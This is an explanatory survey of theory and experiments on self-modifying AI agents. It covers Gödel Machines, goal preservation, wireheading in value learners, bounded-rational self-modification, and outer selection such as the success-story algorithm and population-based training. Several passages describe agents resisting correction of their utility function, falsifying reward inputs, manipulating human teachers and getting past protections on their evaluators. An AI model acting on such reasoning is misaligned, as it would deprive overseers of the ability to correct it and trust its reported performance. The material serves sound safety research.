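One mathematical version of this argument is older than Omohundro's paper. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with a two-part program. One part deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning method, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs.

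The proof searcher works from axioms, which are statements it can use without proof. These describe what each hardware instruction does, what resources each action uses, which inputs count as reward, and whatever the designers know about the environment. They also describe the initial program, including the proof searcher. A program can contain a description of itself because it can be written to print its own text.

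Further axioms state the utility function. In Schmidhuber's main example, this is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life. Searching for proofs uses up some of that life, so the utility function automatically accounts for the time spent searching.

The searcher then tries small programs that write proofs. It gives each program a share of the running time proportional to a preset probability, and it doubles the total time every round, so even an improbable program eventually gets enough. To prevent invalid steps, the programs can add a line to a proof only by quoting an axiom, applying a rule of logic, or recording an observed fact about the machine's own memory.

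A proof-writing program also proposes a rewrite. The machine runs the rewrite only if the proof ends with a "target theorem" that switching to it at a given moment has higher utility than continuing with the current program. A short routine checks that the proof's last line has this form and that there is still time to switch at the given moment. It then hands control to the rewrite, which can replace everything except a few places reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

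The machine can change itself only after proving the target theorem, which states that the new version is better according to the old one. This requirement applies even when the machine replaces its utility function or the requirement itself. The goal-preservation argument is therefore built into its code as a condition on every change.

### What global optimality means

Schmidhuber claims that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, so the machine cannot get stuck at a local optimum by accepting a small improvement too early. For example, suppose a machine has 100 days to live and earns 6 units of reward a day. It considers a rewrite that would earn 7 a day but delete the proof searcher, for a total of 700. If it kept its current program, it would find a rewrite after ten days that earned 9 a day, for a total of 870 (ten days at 6 and ninety at 9). Switching now is therefore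 worse, and the machine cannot prove otherwise if its axioms are true. If the first rewrite instead kept the searcher running at the same speed, the machine would still find the better one after ten days and earn 880 in total, so it could accept the first rewrite.

The general theorem holds because keeping the current program includes continuing to search for rewrites. The utility of keeping it therefore already reflects every rewrite that the search would find later. If a rewrite has higher utility than keeping the current program, making it now is better than waiting for a later one.

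The guarantee is relative to the machine's axioms, its utility function and its initial proof searcher. It also covers only the rewrites that the machine makes. If a program earning 9 a day exists but the machine cannot prove that switching to it is worthwhile, the machine will keep earning 6 a day for as long as it runs. Its results will be the same as if it were stuck at a local optimum, even though it made no greedy mistake.

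Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove, but replies that humans could not do much about them either. This is only partly convincing, because people often adopt an improvement after trying it, without anything close to a proof. His machine can reason about probabilities, so it could prove that an experiment is worth running in expectation, but it would still need that proof before rewriting itself to run the experiment.

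Schmidhuber emphasises that the machine contains no unmodifiable software. It may even build itself faster hardware if it can prove that doing so is worthwhile. However, the initial axioms, utility function and gate remain in force until a rewrite passes the original test. They are fixed only in the weakest sense, staying constant during the update they govern, but they also determine what may replace them. A mistake in the initial utility function can therefore persist through any number of rewrites.

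The machine can also reach a degenerate optimum without changing its utility function. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular bits of memory read 11, and only outside inputs can change those bits. The machine cannot set them itself, but it may be able to make something outside do so. Schmidhuber notes that in some "uninteresting environments" the best policy is to repeat one action that activates a pleasure centre, as fast as possible and forever. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and this is correct by its own utility function. Whether an environment is uninteresting in this way depends on whether the machine can control the source of its reward, and a clever machine is more likely to gain that control.

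### The cost of proofs, and trust in them

The initial proof search is efficient only in theory. If some program would find a proof in a certain number of steps, the search takes at most a constant multiple of that number, but the constant depends on the inverse of the program's initial probability. Suppose that proof-writing programs use ten equally likely kinds of instruction, and that the first useful program has twenty instructions and runs for 1,000 steps. Its probability is 1 in 10^20, so the search takes roughly 10^23 steps, or about three million years at a billion steps a second. The machine can speed up its searcher, but it has to find the first proof with the original one.

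Schmidhuber expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones. A machine can prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the effort without calculating its lifetime reward. In another of his examples, an agent has an empty fridge at 8:00 p.m. and the shops close at 8:30. It needs to prove only that leaving now is better than going hungry, and can work out the details of the route later. But proofs about complicated programs in uncertain environments are still hard to find, and self-rewriting coding agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine test their rewrites instead of proving them beneficial.

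Another difficulty is whether the machine can rely on proofs it has not found yet. The optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning they never prove both a statement and its negation. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system powerful enough for this purpose cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, a related result, shows that such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only if it can prove S itself. The machine therefore cannot establish in general that whatever it proves in future will be true.

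This matters when the machine's successor will also rewrite itself. The successor will change itself only after proving that the change is useful. But if it uses the same axioms as the machine, Löb's theorem prevents the machine from concluding that any change the successor proves useful will be useful. The machine could instead approve a successor with weaker axioms, whose reliability it can prove, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

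Schmidhuber answers a similar worry, that a good first rewrite might lead to destructive later ones. The machine makes the first change only if it can prove that the change is useful given all the later changes it will lead to, so one proof covers them all. This argument holds whenever the machine finds such a proof, but the objection from Löb's theorem is that it may seldom find one. Rewrites that leave the proof searcher unchanged may avoid the problem, since the machine would then rely on the same later proofs whether or not it made the rewrite.

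### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt and colleagues study perfectly rational agents instead of proof search. At each step, their agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step, then receives an observation. Its utility function scores each step from 0 to 1, based on the history so far, and a factor γ discounts later scores.

The model lets the agent make any modification at any time. Real agents have fewer opportunities to modify themselves, so a proof that this agent will not do so also covers them. Modifications include accidents, such as a Mars rover damaging its computer by running into a rock. Ordinary learning does not count as modification, because a policy takes the whole history into account and so can respond differently as experience accumulates.

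Suppose that the current policy is π and the current utility function is u. After history h, the agent considers an action a that would install policy π′ and utility function u′, and would lead to an observation e. Three kinds of agent calculate the value of this action differently, with E standing for the expected value over possible observations:

- Hedonistic: E[u′(hae) + γV(hae)], where the value V of the rest also uses whatever utility function is in force at each moment.
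- Ignorant: E[u(hae) + γV(hae)], where V uses u throughout and assumes that the current policy π will continue to act.
- Realistic: E[u(hae) + γV(hae)], where V uses u throughout but assumes that the new policy π′ will act.

| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Policy it expects to act | Attitude to self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either | Seeks it | Cares only about surviving to enjoy its score |
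| Ignorant | Current | Current | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Current | Future | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

The hedonistic agent does best by installing the constant evaluator, which gives it the maximum total of 1/(1 − γ). This is true even if the agent correctly predicts how the new utility function will change its behaviour, because it has no remaining standard by which the changed behaviour is bad.

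The ignorant agent judges the future by the right standard but predicts it wrongly. It assumes that its current policy will continue whatever it does. If two actions do the same thing in the world but install different policies, the agent therefore predicts the same future for both and values them equally. Even if one of the new policies were useless, the agent would have no reason to prefer the other.

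The realistic agent's initial policy is optimal by its original utility function, and the theorem shows that every policy it later installs will also act optimally by that function. The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a policy that would act worse than the original after some observation. Every observation has positive probability in the model, so installing that policy has strictly lower expected value than keeping the original, and an optimal agent will not install it.

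For example, suppose a new policy matches the old one after 99% of observations but earns 10 fewer units after the remaining 1%. If γ is 0.9, installing the new policy reduces the expected value by 0.9 × 0.01 × 10, or 0.09 units. A perfect optimiser will reject the policy to avoid even this small loss.

The agent may still modify itself when the change does no harm, for instance by installing a faster program that behaves the same way. The theorem covers only situations that the agent's choices can lead to, so a later policy might behave badly in situations the agent will never reach.

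### Hibbard's proposition and the conditions

Bill Hibbard had proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions*. His agent's policy chooses both an action and the next policy, selecting the pair with the highest value according to its present utility function. He showed that the optimal policy will always choose itself. A strictly better policy would have to make a more valuable choice after some observation, which is impossible because the optimal policy already selects the best available pair.

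Hibbard assumes that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, since it otherwise has no reason to make the effort. Schmidhuber's target theorem normally requires this too, although he also describes a variant that accepts a rewrite if the machine proves it is no worse. Everitt and colleagues point out that requiring strict improvement makes Hibbard's statement hold even for ignorant agents, because it stops them from making changes to which they are indifferent. Their own theorem does not need this requirement and shows that every optimal realistic policy is safe in this respect, whereas Hibbard shows only that a safe optimal policy exists.

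The argument depends on at least three conditions. The agent must judge the future by its current utility function, and it must predict how a modification will change its later behaviour. Everitt and colleagues' theorem also assumes that neither the utility function nor the agent's beliefs about its observations depend on the modification.

The last condition excludes some cases in which a change of goals would be sensible. Suppose someone offers to plant a million trees if the tree-planting agent gives up its goal. Accepting may be the agent's best choice by its present goal. The same is true of an agent whose utility function directly rewards self-modification. Hibbard excludes the tree offer by assuming instead that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. That assumption fails for an agent that bargains with people who can inspect its code.

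Even when all three conditions hold, the agent protects its utility function but not necessarily the information that the function uses. For example, the utility of Everitt and colleagues' chess-playing agent is the reward it receives through a text interface. If the agent is realistic, it will not set its utility to 1, because it would then win fewer games and receive less reward. But their theorem does not rule out the agent altering the chessboard program to send full reward whether or not it wins. The agent would then be falsifying the input to the scoring procedure, as Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic did. The tree-planting agent avoids this only if its utility function depends on the trees themselves and not on the reading of a tree counter.

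### Learners that do not meet the conditions

The argument requires an agent to judge the future by its present goals, but many common learning algorithms do not work this way. Everitt and colleagues say that reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards, have an incentive to modify themselves if they are built to optimise the reward at each step. This can happen with Q-learning, a standard method that stores an estimate of the value of each action in each situation. After every action, it moves the estimate for that action towards the reward received plus the estimated value of what comes next. If an action happens to edit the reward program, the edited program supplies the next reward and the estimate for that action rises. The algorithm never compares this reward with what the old program would have given.

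Planning algorithms often treat the agent as something outside the world it acts on, so their predictions leave out any action that could change the agent. Everitt and colleagues say that agents built this way are typically "ignorant". Such an agent might protect its goals from every danger except its own modifications.

An agent therefore has to be designed to be realistic, and it needs accurate knowledge of how it works. The theorem assumes that the agent knows which actions will modify it and how. Everitt and colleagues consider it an important next step to replace this assumption with a general ability to learn the consequences of modifications. Until then, the theorem does not cover a mistake like the one in the GOLEM example, where the system adopts a program without foreseeing that it will damage the system's architecture.

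Meeting the conditions also makes an agent harder to correct. If the designers gave a realistic agent the wrong utility function and later try to fix it, the agent will resist for the same reason it resists wireheading, which is that the change is a loss by its present goals. Designers can lock an evaluator against the learner and still change it themselves, but an agent that protects its own goals has a reason to stop anyone from changing them.

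Resistance to goal changes is a particular problem for agents that are supposed to learn their goals. Everitt and colleagues note that if learning changes the initial utility function, a realistic agent will have an incentive to modify itself so that it stops learning.

### How a value learner can still wirehead

A value learner is an agent that is uncertain which utility function is correct and updates its opinion from experience. *Value learners & wireheading*, an essay about a design Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011, gives the example of a drone delivering a sandwich. The drone does not know whether its customer is at home or at work and considers the two equally likely, but it can find out for a small cost.

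Suppose that a correct delivery is worth 1 and finding out the location subtracts 0.1. If the drone judges by its current mixture of goals, each destination is worth 0.5 whatever it learns, so finding out leaves it with 0.4. If it judges by the goals it will have afterwards, finding out leaves it with 0.9. A sensible value learner must therefore judge by its future utility function, which the goal-preservation argument rules out.

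In Dewey's exact design, this does not lead to ordinary wireheading. The rule that links experience to goals is part of the agent's definition, and the agent applies it when it predicts the future. Rewriting the stored goals would not change which goals the rule assigns to a given history. The essay points out that the design is equivalent to a single utility function over histories, so in a sense the agent still has one constant standard.

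Real agents can only approximate this calculation, and approximating it brings the problem back. Suppose an agent always looks ten steps ahead. It now cares about steps 1 to 10, but at step 1 it will care about steps 2 to 11. By its present standard, any effort its future self makes for the sake of step 11 is wasted, so it gains by modifying itself to look only nine steps ahead at step 1, eight at step 2, and so on. Each modification protects what the agent cares about at the start, but if it carried them all through, by step 10 it could no longer plan ahead.

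In the discussion below the essay, its author compares this to a hedonist who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan that falls due after that. Two years later, he will be worrying about repayment, so the plan works better if he can also prevent himself from worrying. An agent that cannot modify itself might do something similar indirectly. For example, a Go program that predicts it will later value positions in the "wrong" way could make a weaker move now to limit its later options.

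A value learner that learns from people may also gain by influencing them if it scores actions by its predicted future utility function. One example is a system that flags handwritten 9s and updates its utility function from human corrections. The essay proposes testing such designs by imagining a magic button that rewrites human brains. If pressing the button would have positive expected utility for the system, the design has a problem, even if the system only flags pictures.

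The proposed remedy is to have the system predict its future updates with a model that leaves out any influence of its own actions on them. The system could still gain by learning but would predict no benefit from manipulating its teachers. The model does not have to be accurate. The author admits that this seems like a strange sort of doublethink, though it somewhat resembles how people reason about moral information. The remedy also adds a component that needs protection, because the incentive to manipulate people would return if the system corrected the model's deliberate error while improving its other predictions.

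### Agents that optimise imperfectly

The theorem about realistic agents assumes perfect optimisation, which no agent in a complex environment is likely to achieve. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that a nearly perfect agent is not always nearly safe.

An ε-optimiser is an agent whose choice is worth at most ε less than the best available choice. If such an agent can modify itself and is an ε-optimiser at the start, its expected loss from step t onward can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1), where γ is the discount factor. This bound grows exponentially with t until it reaches the maximum of 1/(1 − γ), at which the agent has lost everything.

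The reason is discounting, which makes a loss of size δ at step t worth only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start. Being an ε-optimiser at the start limits this discounted loss, so the actual loss can be much larger if it comes later. With γ equal to 0.9 and ε equal to 0.01, an agent can earn at most 10 from any step onwards, and the bound on the actual loss grows as follows.

| Step | Bound on the expected loss from that step onwards |
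|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 |

Tětek and colleagues also construct an agent that comes close to the bound. Each of its policies installs the next one in a series. With the numbers above, the agent could earn full utility for 66 steps, then install a policy that earns nothing and continue with such policies forever. It would still qualify as an ε-optimiser, because the loss, discounted to the first step, is 0.9^66 × 10, or slightly less than 0.01.

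An agent that makes equally small errors but cannot modify itself does not deteriorate in this way, because its policy stays the same. If that policy is within ε of the best in every situation, the loss stays within ε. When an agent can modify itself, only the choices made under earlier policies guarantee the quality of later ones, and those choices give little weight to the distant future.

Imperfect knowledge is less dangerous in their model. If a perfect optimiser has a utility function that is wrong by at most ε per step, its loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 out of 10 with the same numbers. An error of up to 0.01 in the probabilities of observations causes a loss of at most about 1.65. The loss from a wrong discount factor is also bounded, and none of these three bounds grows with time. In all these cases, the agent correctly sees that a worse successor would be worse when judged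 by its own slightly mistaken goals and beliefs, so it does not install one.

The comparison favours agents with imperfect knowledge partly because the model limits their errors to beliefs about the outside world and assumes they know exactly what each new policy will do. A real agent could misjudge its own new code and make a harmful modification out of ignorance, which would be a failure to optimise in the model's sense.

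Tětek and colleagues give worst-case bounds and do not claim that typical agents will decline so quickly. They use a simple model of error, allow unlimited self-modification, and assume that nobody can correct the agent. They acknowledge that the decline does not matter to someone who really values the future as little as the discount factor implies. But designers often use discounting because planning for the distant future is too hard to compute, and they may care a lot about what the agent does at step 67.

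The agent may be unable to solve the problem even if it knows that it makes mistakes, because its reasoning about them is subject to the same errors. When ε is 0, the bound reduces to the result of Everitt and colleagues, except that it holds only with probability 1, so it excludes sequences of observations that have no chance of occurring.

Another inequality in the paper suggests a practical safeguard. In any situation where the initial policy is still within ε of the best, replacing the current policy with the initial one can lose at most ε, and it may recover much more. A stored copy of the original program would therefore be a low-risk fallback for as long as the original remains competent. Both the copy and the decision to restore it would have to be out of the agent's reach, because an agent that has installed a useless policy cannot be relied on to undo the change.

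## The case for relying on selection from outside

Outer selection does more than restore a stored copy of one agent. It keeps or copies the learners that get good results and discards the rest, regardless of how the learners score themselves.

### Menezes's argument

Menezes thinks that without selection from outside, an advanced AI will eventually stop doing anything. He contrasts designed systems, which are given an explicit utility function, with evolved organisms, which have only an implicit one, to persist. Pain, hunger, loneliness and the desire for status guide an organism's behaviour. Individuals differ in how strongly they feel each, but variations that do not lead to survival and reproduction die out.

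Menezes points out that either a designed utility function or the means of reading it must belong to the system's own program, though people usually think of the function as part of the environment, which the system can consult but not control. Designers can try to protect this part of the program, but a superintelligence (a system far more capable than people in almost every field) could by definition find ways around the protection that no human designer would think of. It might rewrite its own program or manipulate someone into doing so. He concludes that the system will eventually be able to change its utility function.

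Menezes uses the example of a sliding-blocks puzzle. Eight numbered blocks and one empty space fill a three-by-three grid, and the system has to put the blocks in order. Its score is 100 minus the number of moves if the blocks are in order, and 0 minus the number of moves if they are not. The shortest solution takes two moves, so the best score the system can get by solving the puzzle is 98. Menezes then lets the system replace its utility function with one that always returns infinity. No arrangement of the blocks can score higher, so the system leaves them where they are and becomes inert.

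He argues that this applies to any useful work. Work always uses up something limited, such as moves, time or energy, so a function that motivates it must have a maximum, and a function that always returns infinity will exceed that maximum. An evolved system is different because anything that becomes inert fails to persist.

### Which function scores the rewrite?

Menezes compares a utility of infinity with a utility of 98, but the two come from different utility functions. The comparison of the plans below assumes that the rewrite takes one move and that the system then stops.

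| Plan | Score by the original function | Score by the function in force at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the puzzle in two moves | 98 | 98 |
| Rewrite the function and stop | −1 | Infinity |

The argument therefore assumes that the system values the future reading of its utility function, like the hedonistic agents that Everitt and colleagues describe. A system that judges outcomes by its present function prefers the solution by 99 points. The goal-preservation theorems imply that such a system would leave its function alone even if it could easily change it. Menezes's point about protection shows that a superintelligence could reach its utility function, but not that it would want to change it.

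Without this premise, a designed system need not become inert, but a reassuring part of Menezes's conclusion also fails. He thinks a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, is dangerous only until it gets past the protection on its utility function. He argues that better protection makes it more dangerous, because it has longer to start its own evolutionary process. But a system that judged changes to itself by its present goal would never reach the harmless stage and would go on making paperclips.

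Even a system that values the future reading might stay active. It can't improve on a single score of infinity, but if it adds up scores over time, it has a reason to keep itself running, just as the chess-playing agent had a reason to stop anyone from reversing its rewrite. It could then defend itself very actively while being useless at its task.

The case for outside selection holds however learners judge their own rewrites. Suppose 40 out of 100 puzzle-solving learners install an evaluator that returns a score of 100 a day, and then solve nothing. If someone outside counts the solved puzzles, discards those 40 and replaces them with copies of the others, the inflated scores don't affect which learners are kept. Any learner can still wirehead, but the tendency doesn't spread because the learners that do it aren't copied.

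This works only if the learners cannot tamper with the outside count, and Menezes's argument about protection applies to that count too. In genetic programming, people evolve computer programs by making survival depend on solving a chosen problem. Menezes notes that no such system has escaped the constraints of its environment, but he expects a superhuman one to do so, after which its drive to persist would override everything else. He thinks evolution can keep an intelligence active, but people cannot control what it does.

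### A slow outer loss and a fast inner one

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern gives selection the more limited role of correcting learners that do most of their learning in other ways. A loss is a measure of error that a learner tries to reduce. In Gwern's account, an "outer" loss such as death or bankruptcy is slow and wasteful but measures the result that matters. An "inner" loss gives quick, detailed feedback but may measure the wrong thing.

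A learner gets very little information from an outer loss alone. A company, for example, makes millions of decisions and then either survives or goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy does not show whether the cause was the accountant, the location or a new law, so the only general way to learn from it is to compare many companies. Methods that trace results back to particular decisions learn much faster. Gwern reports that one method that builds a model of its environment can learn to balance a pole on a cart in as few as 10 attempts, while standard methods without a model can struggle to do it in 10,000.

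But an inner loss alone can go wrong without anyone noticing. A company that judges itself by its number of daily users may gain users while losing money on each one, until bankruptcy eventually stops it. Gwern concludes that a learner can rely less on the outer loss as its inner loss improves, but should not drop it entirely while their optima differ.

Selection also needs accurate copying to produce steady improvement. Companies vary and some fail, but a successful company cannot clone itself, and a division it spins off may lack whatever made the parent successful. Gwern thinks this is why companies have not evolved into ever more efficient forms, and why bankruptcy does little more than maintain a minimum standard. Even that can be slow, since a large company may take decades to fail. Software can be copied exactly, so selection should work better on artificial learners.

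### Why pain has to hurt

Gwern uses the same idea to explain why pain is unpleasant rather than a neutral warning. A mind that felt pleasure whenever it followed its plan would enjoy running across burning sand to reach water, even if the plan was mistaken and there was no water. Damage to the body causes pain whether or not the mind expected it, so pain can correct the plan.

People who cannot feel pain, because of leprosy, diabetes or a rare mutation, often injure themselves badly without noticing. The physician Paul Brand spent years trying to develop a substitute for pain, using gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and warned the wearer. Patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient. When the system gave electric shocks instead, some patients switched it off before doing something dangerous and switched it back on afterwards.

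Brand's patients knew what the device was for and had good reason to protect their hands, but they still disabled it whenever it got in the way. This suggests that understanding the purpose of an evaluator does not always stop a learner from bypassing it. The evidence is anecdotal and covers only a few patients, but examples of real learners who could switch off their own warning signal are rare.

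People cannot turn off natural pain at will, but they can accept it for a large enough expected benefit, as with an injection. Every plan therefore has to take pain into account, but pain does not rule a plan out. For an individual, it is much like the immutable intrinsic cost in LeCun's design. Gwern treats the painfulness of pain as an outer loss, but it can also be seen as a middle level between death and everyday plans. Selection shaped pain over many generations, and it now serves as a warning before individuals suffer the failure that selection acts on. On this view, selection and a protected evaluator belong to the same system, because selection produces the evaluator.

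### Agents with evolved rewards

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes a two-level learner built for a capture-the-flag version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to take each other's flags, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins.

Agents that received only the result of the match learned nothing, because one result gives very little information about thousands of actions. The game also awards points for events such as capturing a flag. Each agent therefore had a table that assigned an internal reward to each of 13 possible point values. The agent used ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise its total internal reward, and this inner process could not edit the table.

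An outer process adjusted the tables. The researchers trained 30 agents at once by having them play with and against each other on randomly generated maps. The outer process used the results to estimate how likely one agent was to beat another. If an agent did badly enough, it copied the better agent's network, table and settings. Each copied reward or setting then had a small chance of changing, usually by 20% up or down. The new version played 1,000 games before the process could alter it again.

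For example, agent A might give itself 5 for tagging an opponent and 1 for a capture, while agent B gives itself 1 for a tag and 10 for a capture. In one match, A makes 40 tags and no captures, and B makes 10 tags and 3 captures. A's internal reward is 200 and B's is only 40, but B's team wins. If this keeps happening, A will end up with a copy of B's reward table. Multiplying every reward in A's table by 100 would raise its internal reward to 20,000 without winning it any more matches. Inflating the inner evaluator has no benefit because the outer process doesn't use its output.

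The trained agents beat strong human players. In two-on-two matches, pairs of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans. An earlier kind of agent with hand-tuned rewards stopped improving before it reached the level of strong humans. However, the new agents also had a different memory system, so their evolved rewards may not explain the whole difference.

The experiment supports the claim that an evaluator can change without becoming degenerate if an outside result decides which changes survive. But it did not test what an agent would do if it could edit its own table or the record of who won.

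It also shows that selection corrects only the weaknesses it tests for. After six hours of playing against the agents on one fixed map, two professional games testers could win consistently by learning and avoiding the agents' preferred routes. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time. During training, the agents had played each other on random maps and had never faced opponents who had spent hours studying them on the same map.

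### A gate based on lifetime reward

Selection can also work on successive versions of a single learner. *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (Schmidhuber, 1994) describes a system that changes the probabilities of its own future instructions, including the instructions that make such changes, so it can modify its own learning method. A fixed procedure, later called the success-story algorithm, decides which changes to keep.

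Before each change, the system stores the old values, the time and the total reward so far. When the algorithm runs, it compares the average reward per unit of time since the latest surviving change with the average since the previous surviving change, or since the system started if there is none. If the average since the latest change is not higher, the algorithm restores the old values and tests the previous change in the same way.

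If R(t) is the total reward at time t, and the surviving changes were made at times t₁, t₂ and so on, the test ensures that

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)]/(t − t₁) < [R(t) − R(t₂)]/(t − t₂) < …

Suppose a learner has a total reward of 20 at time 100, and made its only change at time 60, when the total was 9. It has earned 11 in the 40 steps since then, or 0.275 per step. That is above its lifetime average of 20/100, or 0.20, so the algorithm keeps the change. If the total at time 100 had been 14, the rate since the change would have been 5/40, or 0.125, which is below the lifetime average of 0.14, so the algorithm would undo the change.

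In the first case, the rate since a second change at time 80 would have to exceed 0.275, not just 0.20. If the total at time 80 was 15, the rate since then is 5/20, or 0.25, so the algorithm undoes the second change but keeps the first. If the total was 14, the rate is 0.30 and the algorithm keeps both changes.

These averages include the time spent learning and everything that happened after later changes. A change that has no benefit of its own but makes later changes better can therefore survive. But a harmful change can survive too. Suppose a learner earns 0.2 per step until time 60, makes a change that cuts this to 0.1, and at time 70 makes another that raises it to 0.5. By time 100 it has earned 28 in total. Its average is 0.4 since time 60 and 0.5 since time 70, both above its lifetime average of 0.28, so both changes stay. Schmidhuber accepts that some changes will be useful only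 by chance. He does not consider this a disaster, because the system can still remove a bad change with a later modification.

In *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (1997), Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering tested the success-story algorithm on a maze with up to seven goals. Their learner searched for short programs that would reach each goal. When it found one, it made the instructions in that program more likely in later searches. This could make the learner too specialised. After it found the simplest program for reaching the fifth goal, its probabilities favoured that program so strongly that they hindered the search for the sixth. When too much time passed without reward, the success-story algorithm undid some of the changes, which sped up the search.

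The learner needed about 873,000 steps for the whole series of tasks with the algorithm, compared with 1,820,000 without it. It ended with 63 changes in force, compared with 996 without the algorithm. This is fairly direct evidence that an outside gate can rescue a learner that has weakened its own search.

Besides comparing averages, the gate depends on a minimum probability that Schmidhuber sets for every instruction and the learner cannot change. The system is allowed to delay the test because some changes take time to pay off, but it might learn to delay it forever. The minimum prevents this because the instruction that ends the delay always has some chance of being run. It also stops the learner from giving up exploration completely.

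Neither safeguard protects the source of the reward. Suppose the learner with a total of 9 at time 60 finds a way to give itself a reward of 100 per step. By time 100, its reward rate since the change is 100 and its lifetime average is about 40, so the algorithm keeps the change. If at time 80 the learner made another change that returned it to earning reward honestly at 0.3 per step, the algorithm would undo that repair. A gate based on lifetime reward therefore helps against changes that weaken the search, but it also preserves changes that corrupt the objective.

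### When rewards fall for everyone

The success-story algorithm judges a change by comparing one period of the learner's life with another. Abram Demski, who researches the theory of AI agents, shows in *The Credit Assignment Problem* how this can go wrong. He describes an agent that, like the gate in the 1994 report, responds to a rough period by losing its memory and returning to how it was before.

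His counterexample takes any environment and subtracts the time t from the reward at each step. Suppose a learner earns 1 per step until time 60, then makes a change that raises this to 11. At time 100, its lifetime average is 5 and its average since the change is 11, so the change should be kept. With the subtraction, the lifetime average becomes −45.5 and the average since the change becomes −69.5. Because the average since the change is now the lower of the two, the algorithm undoes the change, even though it raised the original reward elevenfold.

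The subtraction lowers the average reward since a change made at time s by s/2 more than it lowers the lifetime average. To survive, a change at time 60 would have to beat the learner's lifetime average by more than 30 per step, and a change at time 1,000 by more than 500. Eventually the learner cannot keep any improvement. If t were added to each reward instead, the comparison would be biased in favor of changes, and many harmful ones would survive.

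Subtracting t affects every policy equally, so it should not change which one is best. Demski notes that AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable model of its environment, would have no trouble with the subtraction. A learner without such models could compare versions that run at the same time. The capture-the-flag agents avoid this problem because one team wins the match however the points drift.

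In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber acknowledges that the algorithm, unlike the proofs his later machine requires, only measures the usefulness of past changes and does not necessarily encourage the best ones. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of the field, calls the algorithm promising but notes that nobody had yet scaled self-modifying policies of this kind to modern deep networks.

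### More computation for better performers

The success-story algorithm also follows only one line of changes at a time. Kirsch and Schmidhuber think this slows exploration and makes poor use of parallel hardware. In *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, they propose fitness monotonic execution, which keeps many versions of a network and runs the better ones more often.

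The process starts with a random network that can modify all of its own weights. The network changes itself over 1,000 steps, and the process stores the result as a new version. It then randomly picks the next version to run, with higher odds for those that have earned more reward per step. No separate algorithm proposes changes to the weights. A network may well ruin itself, but it will then get little further computation, and better versions remain in the store. Some self-rewriting coding agents use archives in a similar way.

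Kirsch and Schmidhuber first tested this on a choice between two levers, one of which always gave a reward of 1 and the other 0. After about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection, the process produced a network that always chose the right lever. It did no better than hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best result. At balancing a pole on a cart, however, the self-modifying networks improved faster than hill climbing. The researchers infer that the process had selected better ways of self-modifying as well as better behaviour. In a third test, the levers swapped rewards at random intervals, and the networks learned to switch levers, but only if they received the reward as an input.

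The tasks are very small, and the researchers call their evaluation minimalistic. But the experiments show that a learner can start with almost no useful learning method and find a useful one, if something outside it keeps the better versions.

### Is selection a fixed component?

Each of these systems changes a great deal of itself, but each also has something that the learner cannot change.

| Process | What can change | What the learner cannot change |
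|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag training | Networks, reward tables and settings | Match results and the rule for copying |
| Success-story algorithm | The learner's policy, including how it learns | The test, the stored values and the minimum probabilities |
| Fitness monotonic execution | All of a network's weights | The network's architecture and the rule for sharing computation |

All three also assume that the learner cannot forge the results. Outer selection in an artificial system is therefore fixed for the learner, although the designers can still change it. Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether their rule counts as a minimal optimiser, because the networks generate all the changes themselves. The answer makes little difference to whether the rule needs protection, since a network that could allocate computation to itself would no longer need to perform well.

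Unlike a designed test, natural selection did not have to be set up by anyone, and an organism cannot reverse its own death. But natural selection favors only persistence, so people who want a useful learner have to choose their own test and prevent the learner from changing it.

The advantage of selection is that the protected part can be simple. The capture-the-flag process needed only a record of who won, not a value for each tag. But a simple test can select a candidate that was merely lucky, and this is more likely when there are many candidates. If 1,000 useless versions of a learner answer 20 yes-or-no questions by guessing, there is about a 72% chance that at least one will get 17 or more right. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) warns that a self-modifying learner can enlarge the set of candidates itself, and that a test on held-out data certifies an improvement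 only if this set stays limited.

A second test on new tasks removes most of this luck. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote many changes to itself but kept only one, after a confirming run on 256 tasks. The lucky guesser would get only about 128 of 256 new questions right on average.

### Failures that nobody can repeat

Selection improves a population by replacing the members that fail, so it works best where failures do little damage. The capture-the-flag agents could lose thousands of matches and use up only computing time. A bankruptcy does more harm, but other companies survive it and can take over the customers. Selection cannot correct a failure that destroys the whole population or the process that selects from it.

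Restoring an earlier version of the learner does not solve this problem. Schmidhuber stresses that "life is one-way" and that his algorithm can undo changes to the learner but not all of their effects on the world. For example, restoring a household robot's previous program would not rebuild a house it had burned down.

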